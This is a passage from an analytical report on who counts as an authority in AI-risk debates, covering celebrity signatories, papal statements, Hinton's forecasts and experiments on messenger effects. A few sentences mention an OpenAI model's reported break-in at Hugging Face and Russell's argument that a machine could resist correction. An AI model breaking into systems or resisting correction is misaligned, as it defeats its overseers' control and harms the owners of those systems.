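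Who bears the losses from each mistake also matters. Suppose a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, but the company would bear only a tenth of that harm and all the revenue lost to a delay. For the company, a miss is then 9.9 times as bad as a false alarm, and its threshold for delaying release rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. At a 5 per cent risk it would release the system in good faith, using correct arithmetic and the same evidence as everyone else.

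The rule assumes that people can measure the harm from both kinds of error on one scale. It also assumes that the only options are to release or hold back, when a company could run more tests or release to a few users first. If extinction counts as infinite harm, the threshold falls to zero and the rule forbids anything with the slightest chance of causing it, including many useful technologies.

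### Whose values?

Before the 2023 summit, Vallor and Luger asked which technical experts could judge "what makes a harm to you 'significant'". Technical expertise alone doesn't qualify anyone to judge that. Martin Delaney, an AIDS activist, had taken part in a drug trial that doctors stopped because of its side effects. The drug cured him but damaged the nerves in his feet, and he thought it a fair exchange. He wanted patients, not doctors, to judge which risks were worth taking, as Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials* recounts. The doctors may well have known the odds of nerve damage better than he did, but they had no special knowledge of how much that damage would matter to him.

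A good reply to this argument is that it doesn't show that non-technical people are experts. If the seriousness of a miss is a matter of values, then a philosopher, a bishop and a bus driver have equal claims to decide it. In a democracy they do so by voting, and Collins and Evans also treat the right to vote as separate from expertise. An ethicist can point out that somebody's threshold is inconsistent with the risks they accept elsewhere, and a lawyer can say which thresholds the law already sets, but neither has the authority to choose the threshold for everyone else.

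The reply is right about authority, but it leaves elected bodies with two practical problems. First, legislators can't rule on every doubtful test result, so evaluators will make hundreds of small value judgements before a question reaches a vote. Evaluators could at least publish the threshold they used and how the result would change under another one. Second, legislators have to find out what harm the mistakes would do. Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer were too young to vote, but their parents could tell the Senate what a missed danger had done to their families. A teenager who relies on a chatbot for company could likewise describe the harm from a false alarm. Their testimony would not make them experts on AI, but without it legislators would be guessing at the harm.

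## Famous people as voices on AI safety

Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine got a hearing in the Senate because of what had happened to their sons. Actors, princes, popes and Nobel laureates can get a hearing without such an experience because they have public standing, which is authority that comes from fame, office, moral reputation or a following rather than from demonstrated knowledge of the subject.

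### How fame becomes authority

Fame turns into authority in three steps. It first brings attention, since a newspaper is more likely to report a prince's opinion of AI than a pharmacist's. Attention then brings access, because officials who want coverage for a conference or a bill invite people whom reporters will follow. Finally, people treat access as a sign of knowledge. They see an actor on stage with a prime minister and assume that somebody has checked what the actor knows.

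Organisers often don't check whether a famous speaker knows about AI safety, because they invited the person for another reason. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *UN Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance*, the United Nations has appointed celebrated people since 1997 to "lend their names, reputations and energy" to its work. That is a sensible reason to appoint an actor, but it has nothing to do with expertise. An invitation is evidence of knowledge only if the organisers were selecting for knowledge, as the European Commission must when it fills its scientific panel.

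Congress has used film stars in the same way. In May 1985 Jane Fonda, Sissy Spacek and Jessica Lange, who had all recently played farm women on screen, testified to a group of House Democrats about the crisis in American farming. Farmers knew more about the subject, but few could have attracted as much press coverage.

Ban, Park and You count an actor who testifies for a union as a union witness, so their study of congressional witnesses can't show how much celebrities add. But if celebrities are like the groups that House committees call more often once they have a bill, a chair will tend to invite them to build support for the bill rather than to find out what it should contain.

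### Four roles

A famous person can speak about AI in at least four roles, and each needs different evidence. Suppose a footballer warns fans about a chatbot that answers medical questions.

| Role | What the footballer might say | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on experts' views | Pharmacists have found dangerous doses in its answers. | The pharmacists did find this, the footballer reports it correctly, and other pharmacists broadly agree. |
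| Speaking for a constituency | Injured players are using it instead of seeing the team doctor. | The players chose the footballer to speak for them, or their own accounts match. |
| Lending moral authority | Nobody should profit from advice that hurts children. | The footballer has a record or an office that the audience respects, and the claim is about values. |
| Claiming expertise | It gets doses wrong because of the way the company trained it. | The footballer has the training, long study or track record that anyone else would need. |

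Fame alone justifies none of the four. It makes more people listen, but it may or may not change their minds.

Speakers rarely say which role they are in, and they can change roles within a sentence. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, for example, called superintelligent machines immoral and said that nobody knows how to control them. His followers have reason to respect his view of what is immoral, but whether anybody can control such a machine is a factual question, and a clergyman can only repeat what researchers have told him about it.

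### One sentence in 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement calling for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", on a par with pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. More than 350 scientists, researchers and executives had signed it, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in risk of extinction* (2023). The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

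The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe dangers of AI. The centre wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures were worried, meaning that everyone would know this and know that others knew it too. A young researcher who is privately afraid of AI may keep quiet to avoid looking foolish, until a list shows that Geoffrey Hinton is afraid too. *Statement on AI Extinction*, which announced the statement online, likewise expresses the hope that the subject will become one that respectable people discuss.

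The statement was short because its signatories didn't agree on how AI might threaten humanity or on how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the New York Times that he did not want to push a "very large menu" of possible interventions, a remark repeated in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023).

The centre labelled each signatory as either an "AI Scientist" or an "Other Notable Figure". The first 50 names include 29 scientists and 21 other figures. Sam Altman is listed as an other figure, along with Bill Gates and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, while Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both made their names in research, are listed as scientists. This treatment of company leaders is more careful than most news coverage. The labels are still rough, since the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh is listed as a scientist and Gillian Hadfield, a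 legal scholar who holds a research chair in AI, is not.

The Center for AI Safety was less careful in its publicity. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) advertised three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. One of them, Martin Hellman, won it for cryptography, and the centre's own list does not call him an AI scientist.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected that extinction was not the most urgent or most likely danger from AI. They argued that a person using AI recklessly or maliciously could do the same harm much sooner than an AI system acting on its own. They suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was still far off, and said that if the executives believed otherwise, they should have shut down their data centres. They also distrusted executives who expected to profit from AI and be trusted to protect people from it, and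 who had proposed regulations that would strengthen their own position. They wanted more attention for people who had warned about AI's effects on society for years and were missing from what they called an "AI power list".

The complaint about profit applies to Altman but hardly to Hinton, who had left Google that month. The complaint about urgency is stronger, though a distant danger can still deserve early work if the remedy will take decades. The last complaint is hard to answer, because the centre chose to put forward people whose names would impress reporters.

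The security specialist Bruce Schneier was one of the signatories, but two days later he wrote that he didn't think AI could drive humanity extinct (Schneier, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*). He had taken the sentence to mean that AI was a serious risk, like pandemics and nuclear war, but no cause for panic. The headlines about extinction surprised him. He admitted that he could have read the sentence more closely, and decided that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements". The 350 signatories could mean different things by such a vague statement, so a famous name on the list doesn't always show what that person believes.

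### A prince and a podcaster in 2025

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the March 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause in AI development, tried to build a broader alliance with its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that developers could proceed safely and keep control, and the public strongly supported development.

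More than 700 people had signed at the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The total later passed 71,000, including 5,000 signatures from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed. So did Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the actor Stephen Fry, and the musicians Kate Bush and will.i.am.

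The institute chose this mixture deliberately. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that it wanted Bannon and Beck to reach President Trump's supporters while the White House was trying to reduce limits on AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that earlier arguments had "mostly been the nerds versus the nerds". He hoped to make the race to superintelligence so disreputable that the American government would step in. Tegmark had also written to the heads of the big American developers, but he did not expect them to sign. Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk did not sign, nor did anyone notable from their companies, according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI*.

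The famous names brought the attention the institute wanted. Its newsletter (Future of Life Institute, 2025) listed coverage by the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, the Guardian and the Washington Post. But they also dominated the headlines. The Fortune, Engadget and AFP headlines did not name Hinton or Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, and neither did The Independent's *Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Will.i.am join unlikely alliance*. In 2023, by contrast, the New York Times headline had credited the warning to "industry leaders" and the BBC's to "experts".

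Most of the serious criticism was about the proposal rather than the celebrities. Zvi collected the main exchanges in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, who had recently left an AI policy job at the White House, called the statement counterproductive. He argued that any real version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it everywhere would take a global body with enormous power. He also didn't see how researchers could show that superintelligence was safe if the law stopped them from working on it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, agreed with Ball and treated the statement as a demand to stop AI altogether.

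The writer Scott Alexander replied that people can declare a shared aim first and work out the policy later. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a child labour law is far easier to put into practice. Tegmark's comparison justifies signing a statement of aims, but it doesn't resolve Ball's question about research. Someone would still have to decide which experiments come too close to what is forbidden, and the signature of a famous person, such as a duke, doesn't help with that decision.

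The institute's press release defines superintelligence more broadly than the statement does. The statement describes it as AI that beats all humans at "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that can beat all humans at "most" of them. The difference matters because a ban based on the press release's definition would take effect much earlier.

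Some of the famous signatories also went beyond the text they had signed. Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that nobody could understand or control. Neither definition includes this claim, and if it were true, the statement's first condition for lifting the ban could never be met. Prince Harry's remark that progress depends on "how wisely we steer" is more defensible, since it is a view about values, not about what AI can do.

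Famous scientists can also overstate the evidence. Tegmark said in the press release that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". In the institute's poll, 5 per cent supported the existing, unregulated pace of development, and Tegmark seems to have counted everyone else as an opponent. When the poll asked more directly about superintelligence, a clear majority of 64 per cent said that nobody should develop it until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable.

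### The actor at the United Nations

Joseph Gordon-Levitt, best known for the film *Inception*, wrote and spoke about AI for some time before he had an official role. He wrote several articles arguing that companies should pay people whose work they use to train AI, according to a United Nations (2026) biography. In 2025 he spoke at the opening of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's meeting on digital policy. Digital Watch's *Opening Ceremony* lists him on the programme with Norway's prime minister and the president of Mauritius.

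On 17 March 2026 the United Nations (2026) named him its first Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance. The forum describes the job as voluntary and unpaid, for a two-year term from February 2026. The advocate does outreach and does not make policy. The forum wants him to turn complicated debates into stories the public can follow, which is a reasonable thing to ask of an actor and film-maker.

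In July, Joseph Gordon-Levitt addressed governments by video at a UN meeting on AI in Geneva, asking for rules that are effective, enforceable and fair (UN Web TV's *Message by Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance* (2026)). In August, TIME put him on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI (TIME's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt* (2026)). The Federation of American Scientists gave him an award for advocacy and files its *Joseph Gordon-Levitt* page under "expert". That may only be how the website stores biographies, but a visitor could easily think that scientists had examined his knowledge of AI.

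When the New York Times asked Joseph Gordon-Levitt in October 2026 why anyone should listen to an actor, he called it a fair question and answered, "Don't listen to an actor." The A.V. Club's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt, in his new U.N.-appointed role, addresses AI impact* (2026) reported that he recommended Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, Yoshua Bengio, and posts by people who work on alignment, safety and policy. He said he had read these things, so he was "a shortcut" for people who didn't want to.

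This is a good answer, because it claims only to pass on experts' views and tells the audience where to check them. But Russell and Bengio both think AI could cause a catastrophe, and a listener who follows the advice won't hear from Yann LeCun, who thinks they are wrong, or Arvind Narayanan, who thinks other dangers are more pressing.

Gordon-Levitt also doesn't always follow his own sources. In the same interview he said that people shouldn't be scared of AI but should "be concerned about the people building AI" (Ray (2026), in *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Sounds the Alarm on AI Models*). Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that a capable machine with a badly specified goal could resist correction even if its builders meant well. Gordon-Levitt is closer here to Lazar and colleagues, who see the greatest risks in the people who control a technology. That may be the better view, but his listeners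 aren't hearing a summary of Russell's argument.

His most sweeping remark came at a TIME dinner on 14 September, when he said AI companies were behaving in such a way that "the law should be shutting them down" (Dodds (2026), in *‘The Law Should Be Shutting Them Down’*). If he meant that the companies are breaking existing law, he would need to say which company broke which law and how, and a lawyer would be a better judge of that. If he meant that legislators should pass a law to close them, that is a political opinion, and he has as much right to it as any other citizen. The remark also goes well beyond the 2025 statement he signed, which would ban only superintelligence. The Creators Coalition on AI, which he co-founded, isn't against AI either. It asks for openness, fair pay and protection from deepfakes.

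Published criticism of Gordon-Levitt has been mild. The A.V. Club ironically introduced him as "a humble champion" and found the interview fairly basic. O'Brien mentioned that Gordon-Levitt's wife, Tasha McCauley, used to sit on OpenAI's board. She was one of the directors who removed Altman in November 2023. This connection may have given Gordon-Levitt better information about the company than most actors have, a lower opinion of its management, or both.

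Joseph Gordon-Levitt has expertise in one part of the subject. He has acted since childhood, so he can say what acting involves without relying on Russell or Bengio. When asked about Tilly Norwood, an AI character promoted as an actress, he said that a performance needs a performer and compared Norwood to Donald Duck, a character that artists create (Lavin (2026), in *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Compares AI Actor Tilly Norwood to Donald Duck*).

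### Popes and technologists

Popes have mostly confined themselves to moral questions about AI. Pope Francis called for a binding international treaty on AI in his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024. That June he became the first pope to address a G7 summit, and asked its leaders to ban weapons that select and kill people by themselves. "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," he said. His successor, Leo XIV, told cardinals in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had written about workers' rights during the industrial revolution, and the new pope thought AI raised similar questions about dignity, justice and labour.

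Francis objected to autonomous weapons because he thought a human being should decide whom to target. An engineer could not have refuted him by proving that a machine picks its targets more accurately than a soldier. A pope can therefore make this argument without claiming expertise in engineering. His office gives Catholics a reason to listen, but everyone else has to consider the argument on its merits.

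People close to a pope can also gain standing from him. The advisor in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* is Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches the ethics of technology. Benanti is worth hearing because he has studied AI for years, but he signed the 2025 statement for himself, not for the Pope.

Technologists have responded to the Vatican in different ways. Microsoft and IBM signed its *Rome Call for AI Ethics* in 2020, promising among other things that AI would be transparent and impartial. When Leo XIV asked AI's builders in November 2025 to cultivate "moral discernment", the investor Marc Andreessen replied with a mocking picture on X, then deleted it after many people objected. Andreessen's joke gave no reason to think the Pope was wrong. The companies' signatures don't show much either, since general principles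 are easy to accept. The signatures would mean more if Microsoft or IBM could point to a product it had withdrawn or redesigned because of the principles.

### The "godfather of AI"

Newspapers usually introduce Geoffrey Hinton as the "godfather of AI" and a Nobel laureate. He earned both titles through his research on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI models. That research won him a share of both the 2018 Turing Award and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Few people alive have a stronger claim to expertise in how these systems learn.

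Hinton's titles are less helpful on the question reporters now usually call him about, which is whether AI will wipe out humanity. In December 2024 he put the chance of that happening within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. He shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, and reporters call all three godfathers of AI. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement, but LeCun did not. If the award qualified its winners to estimate the risk of extinction, it would support both sides, so a novice has to set it aside and compare their reasons.

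Hinton has been wrong when forecasting outside his own field. In 2016 he said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because within five or ten years AI would read scans better than they could. AI did become very good at reading scans, but hospitals kept training and hiring radiologists. Any radiologist could have told him that they also talk to patients, advise other doctors and carry out procedures. Hinton later conceded that he had spoken too broadly. He was much more accurate about the technology than about the profession, and predicting human extinction requires both kinds of judgement.

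Organisers are not always careful about what a prize was for. Hardin's press release for the 2025 statement announced five Nobel laureates. Besides Hinton, there were two physicists: Frank Wilczek, who won for work on the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and John Mather, who won for measuring radiation left over from the Big Bang. The fourth was the economist Daron Acemoglu, who has studied how automation affects wages, so his opinion carries weight on that part of the subject. The fifth was Beatrice Fihn, who knows a good deal about banning dangerous technologies because she ran a campaign against nuclear weapons. However, the 2017 Peace Prize went to the campaign, and Fihn accepted it on the campaign's behalf.

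Executives are a different case, because outsiders can compare what they sign with what they do. Musk was the most famous person to sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and he was founding his own AI company at the time. This doesn't make the letter wrong, but it makes his signature poor evidence that he thought a pause was necessary. A reporter could have found this out without knowing anything about neural networks.

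### Paid influencers

Online influencers can have followings without winning prizes or holding office, and both AI companies and their critics pay them to reach those followers. Google and Microsoft have hired online creators to promote their AI products. Among the critics, the Future of Life Institute's Digital Media Accelerator funds creators who explain AI and its risks. In February 2026, the institute also announced a national campaign for AI regulation with a budget of several million dollars.

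Followers tend to treat a favourite creator's opinion as that of an independent person who has looked into the matter, but they can't judge whether it is if they don't know that the creator was paid. A paid message can still be true, and a creator may take the money because they already agreed with it. American consumer rules require influencers to disclose that a company has paid them to recommend a product such as a chatbot, but federal election rules don't require the same for a paid political post, such as one praising or attacking a candidate who wants to regulate chatbots.

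### Divisions in Hollywood

In September 2026, while Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction was spreading, The Verge asked people in the film industry what they thought of it. Entertainment unions urged the public to "stay focused on what's already happening", according to the article's opening, reproduced in the Labor Heritage Foundation's *What We're Reading* (2026). The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America East replied to The Verge, but Disney, Netflix, Amazon and Lionsgate did not. The Verge added that the AI tools used in film production seem less dangerous than the systems that frightened Coxon, but do threaten some people's jobs.

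In the same month that Gordon-Levitt called for AI companies to be shut down, the unions instead asked the public to concentrate on present harms. They have a better claim than any single star to speak for a constituency, because their members elect the leaders and can vote them out. That mandate covers pay, consent and working conditions, but it gives the unions no special insight into whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous. Their focus on present harms doesn't commit them to a view on that question.

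Other well-known people in the industry are trying to find acceptable terms for working with AI. The producer Kathleen Kennedy quietly brought together Oscar winners, actors, studio executives and people from Silicon Valley, and in August 2026 the group published its first framework, which supports AI under human control (Rushfield (2026), in *First Look*). The directors Ava DuVernay and Danny Boyle have used generative AI in their own projects. So has Ben Affleck, who also joined Gordon-Levitt's coalition. Will.i.am makes music with AI and signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. These positions are consistent, since a musician can like using AI to make music and still oppose building a machine that outthinks humanity.

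## Whether the messenger changes what the public believes

The Future of Life Institute recruited Steve Bannon and Prince Harry for its 2025 statement, hoping that people who ignore computer scientists would listen to somebody else. This strategy relies on the messenger effect, the difference in an audience's response caused by who delivers a message rather than by its content. To measure it, researchers have to give similar audiences the same message under different names, which very few studies of AI have done. Pollsters more often ask people whom they trust. This is easier, but it doesn't measure influence, because someone can trust professors and still get most of their opinions from a podcast.

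### Whom Americans say they trust

In autumn 2025 the polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults, in a survey for the Future of Life Institute, whom they would trust for guidance on AI safety. University AI researchers ranked first, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), gives a combined figure of 69 per cent for AI researchers and international bodies, and reports much lower scores for AI companies and their leaders. One in five respondents trusted nobody.

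Worrying about AI did not make people more willing to trust those who warn about it. Among respondents who were very concerned about its long-term impact, 30 per cent trusted no one, as did 26 per cent of those who knew most about what current systems can do. The people who knew least trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers.

Respondents also got their information on AI mainly from social media, traditional news and science communicators, rather than from the people they trusted most. A university researcher's warning therefore usually reaches the public through someone else, who decides which part of it to pass on.

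The institute campaigns on this issue. It published the poll results three days before launching the Statement on Superintelligence, and Hardin's press release for the statement drew on them. Before asking about superhuman AI, the pollsters told respondents that many AI researchers think it could follow human-level AI within months or even weeks. That could have made people more cautious about developing it, but is less likely to have affected whether they preferred professors to executives.

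*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. The surveys, each of 1,500 to 1,750 adults, used 13 questions grouped into five factors: credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. AI scientists had the worst overall score. The table shows average scores out of 5 for some of the questions; higher scores are more favourable.

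| Question | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the gap to one part of the prudence factor, the belief that AI science causes unintended consequences. AI scientists scored lowest on that question in both 2024 and 2025. The explanation fits the comparison with climate scientists, where the gap was widest on unintended consequences (0.66 points), though it was almost as wide on trustworthiness (0.65). It fits the comparison with scientists in general less well, because the gap was slightly wider on trustworthiness (0.59) than on unintended consequences (0.52). Americans think AI scientists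 are nearly as competent as other scientists but are less sure of AI scientists' honesty and values.

A separate survey supports the finding about consequences. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 American adults for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Almost 70 per cent expected the use of AI in science and technology to lead to harmful unintended outcomes, while 52 per cent expected valuable ones. An AI scientist who warns about unintended harm is therefore telling most Americans something they already believe.

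These results are compatible with the high rank of university researchers in the institute's poll, where respondents compared researchers with other possible guides, such as company executives. Walter and colleagues asked people to rate AI scientists as a group, and some may have had company scientists in mind.

### The same message under different names

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran an experiment that could isolate a messenger effect. They preregistered their hypotheses (recorded them before collecting the data) and recruited 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI saves energy, and others read that it consumes as much energy as whole countries. The text came from either a scientist or a journalist, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from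 −100 (negative) to 100 (positive) and, on a similar scale, how likely they were to support certain policies. The table gives the differences from the control group.

| Message and outcome | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Positive message: belief that AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative message: belief that AI helps the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |
| Positive message: support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +14.5 | +16.4 |

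People's responses depended heavily on what they read and hardly at all on who had written it. The messenger clearly mattered only for interest in buying an AI-enabled fridge, which rose slightly more when a scientist praised the fridge than when a journalist did (p = 0.036). Brodeur and colleagues measured so many outcomes that one such result could easily be due to chance. They also cite a 2019 home-heating study in which Hafner and colleagues varied how knowledgeable and trustworthy the messenger was and found that this made no difference either.

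The journalist in this experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions drew on science. A journalist offering a personal hunch might have done worse. The messages were also about electricity use, which is easier to picture than a machine escaping human control.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes a similar test in which 1,601 Americans read a message arguing for a policy. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Those told that an AI model had written the message changed their support for the policy about as much as the others did.

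Both experiments suggest that a short label matters little once people have read the argument. But fame probably helps most in getting people's attention, which neither experiment tested because participants had already agreed to read whatever the researchers gave them. An anonymous "scientist" also lacks the millions of fans and enemies that Elon Musk has.

People respond to what they learn about a source's competence. Orchinik, Dubey and Gershman (2024) told some of the 2,545 participants in an experiment how widely climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. This raised belief in human-caused warming, and up to about 40 per cent of the effect came from participants seeing the scientists as more credible, especially as more skilled. Someone warning about extinction from AI cannot gain credibility in this way, because surveys of AI researchers show no comparable agreement.

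### Hawking, Musk and a YouTuber

The closest thing to a test of whether famous people change public beliefs about AI risk began in December 2022. Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, showed ten news items to 500 Americans and Dutch people, with 50 people seeing each item (Otto, 2023, *Paper Summary*). The items included a video of Musk, one by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and a CNN video and a CNBC article about warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking.

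Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, before and after seeing their item. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Participants also listed the most likely causes of extinction, and on average 40 per cent moved AI up their list or added it. That share ranged from 26 to 64 per cent across items.

In the comments under Otto's summary, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggested that CNN's Hawking video had done especially well because people regard Hawking as a genius and don't associate him with a political side. Another reader, Jakub Kraus, pointed out that most of the video was an interview with the documentary maker James Barrat. CNBC's article was mostly about Hawking but had unremarkable effects. Kraus thought Barrat might simply be a good speaker.

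Georgiadis's study could not show whether the messenger made a difference, because every item differed from the others in speaker, argument, length and format. To isolate Hawking's influence, Georgiadis would have had to show two groups the same words and attribute them to Hawking for only one group. The study also had no control group, and someone who sees an alarming video between two identical questions can guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

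The group repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven items, and reported the results in Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*. Items from The Economist, CNBC and CNN raised awareness in about half of their audiences, compared with about 30 per cent for two from Fox News, which fewer participants trusted. Two articles in TIME also had different effects, which trust in the outlet can't explain. Eliezer Yudkowsky's raised the average estimate of extinction risk by 11 percentage points, while one by Barten and Yampolskiy raised it by about 4. Yudkowsky's fame might explain the difference, but so might the content of his article, which called for AI development to be shut down.

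### Musk, Altman and Amodei in a focus group

In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show their reactions. In the first round, in late July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

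In the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July seemed real in August.

The result is plausible, but it doesn't show that the incident alone made the difference, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Engagious does not say how many people took part, and focus groups are usually small, so one persuasive or stubborn person can sway the whole group.

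The tests also compared an appeal to authority with a piece of evidence, rather than one messenger with another. Conservatives might have accepted or rejected the same warning from a retired general. They had some reason to discount the warning they were given, since all three men run companies that sell AI. The script also gave participants little to judge by except who was speaking, whereas an account of a break-in contains details that somebody could check.

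### Nate Soares at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard University for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

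About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similar if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range. This overstates the change, because 61 per cent of the audience stayed in the same range. The average, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

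Newcomers changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, though they acknowledge that two people are very weak evidence.

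Without a control group, the survey can't show how much of the change was due to the event. Some people may have changed their answers because they felt that Soares's audience ought to agree with him, even though the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the true effect was smaller than the measured one. The audience was also unusual: 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of voters in a 2023 national poll.

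Even if the event caused the whole change, nobody can tell how much was due to Soares himself rather than his argument. A little-known graduate student making the same hour-long case might have done as well. A better test would have different speakers give the same talk to two randomly chosen audiences, and ask both audiences the same questions again a month later.

### Celebrities on other subjects

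Nobody appears to have published a randomised experiment on whether a celebrity can change people's minds about AI risk. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a forum post proposing an organisation to research AI safety communication, found groups doing parts of that work but none doing all of it. The best evidence on celebrities therefore comes from studies of other topics.

In Indonesia, the economist Vivi Alatas and colleagues got permission from 46 celebrities and organisations to post messages promoting vaccination from their Twitter accounts at random times. They reported in 2019 that users were much more likely to like or share a message if they could see that a celebrity had written it. Citing a source made users less likely to share a message. The researchers found only suggestive evidence that the campaign changed beliefs about vaccines.

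The actor Angelina Jolie had a clearer effect on behaviour. In May 2013 she wrote in the New York Times that she had had both breasts removed because she carried a gene variant that greatly increases the risk of cancer. Referrals to British genetics clinics more than doubled that summer. In a survey of over 2,500 Americans by Dina Borzekowski and colleagues, about three quarters knew the story, but fewer than one in ten knew enough to compare Jolie's risk with that of a woman without the variant.

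Celebrities may also influence elections. The economists Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore estimated that Oprah Winfrey's endorsement brought Barack Obama about a million extra votes in the 2008 Democratic primaries. They inferred this from how much better he did in places where more people bought her magazine and the books she recommended, so other differences between places could have affected the estimate.

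These effects may not carry over to AI. A woman who read about Jolie could ask her doctor for a test, but someone frightened by an actor's warning about superintelligence has no comparable step to take. An Indonesian singer who recommended vaccination was repeating a view that doctors overwhelmingly support, whereas experts disagree about the risk of extinction from AI. But many people have thought little about AI and may change their opinions easily, which could give a celebrity more influence than on a familiar subject.

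Speaking out can also make the messenger less credible. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025), in *Politicized Scientists*, studied the Twitter posts of 98,000 scientists and found that those who express political views lose some credibility. Scientists may seem political even when they don't mention politics, since *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* reports that warnings about disputed risks affect how people see the scientist's political leanings.

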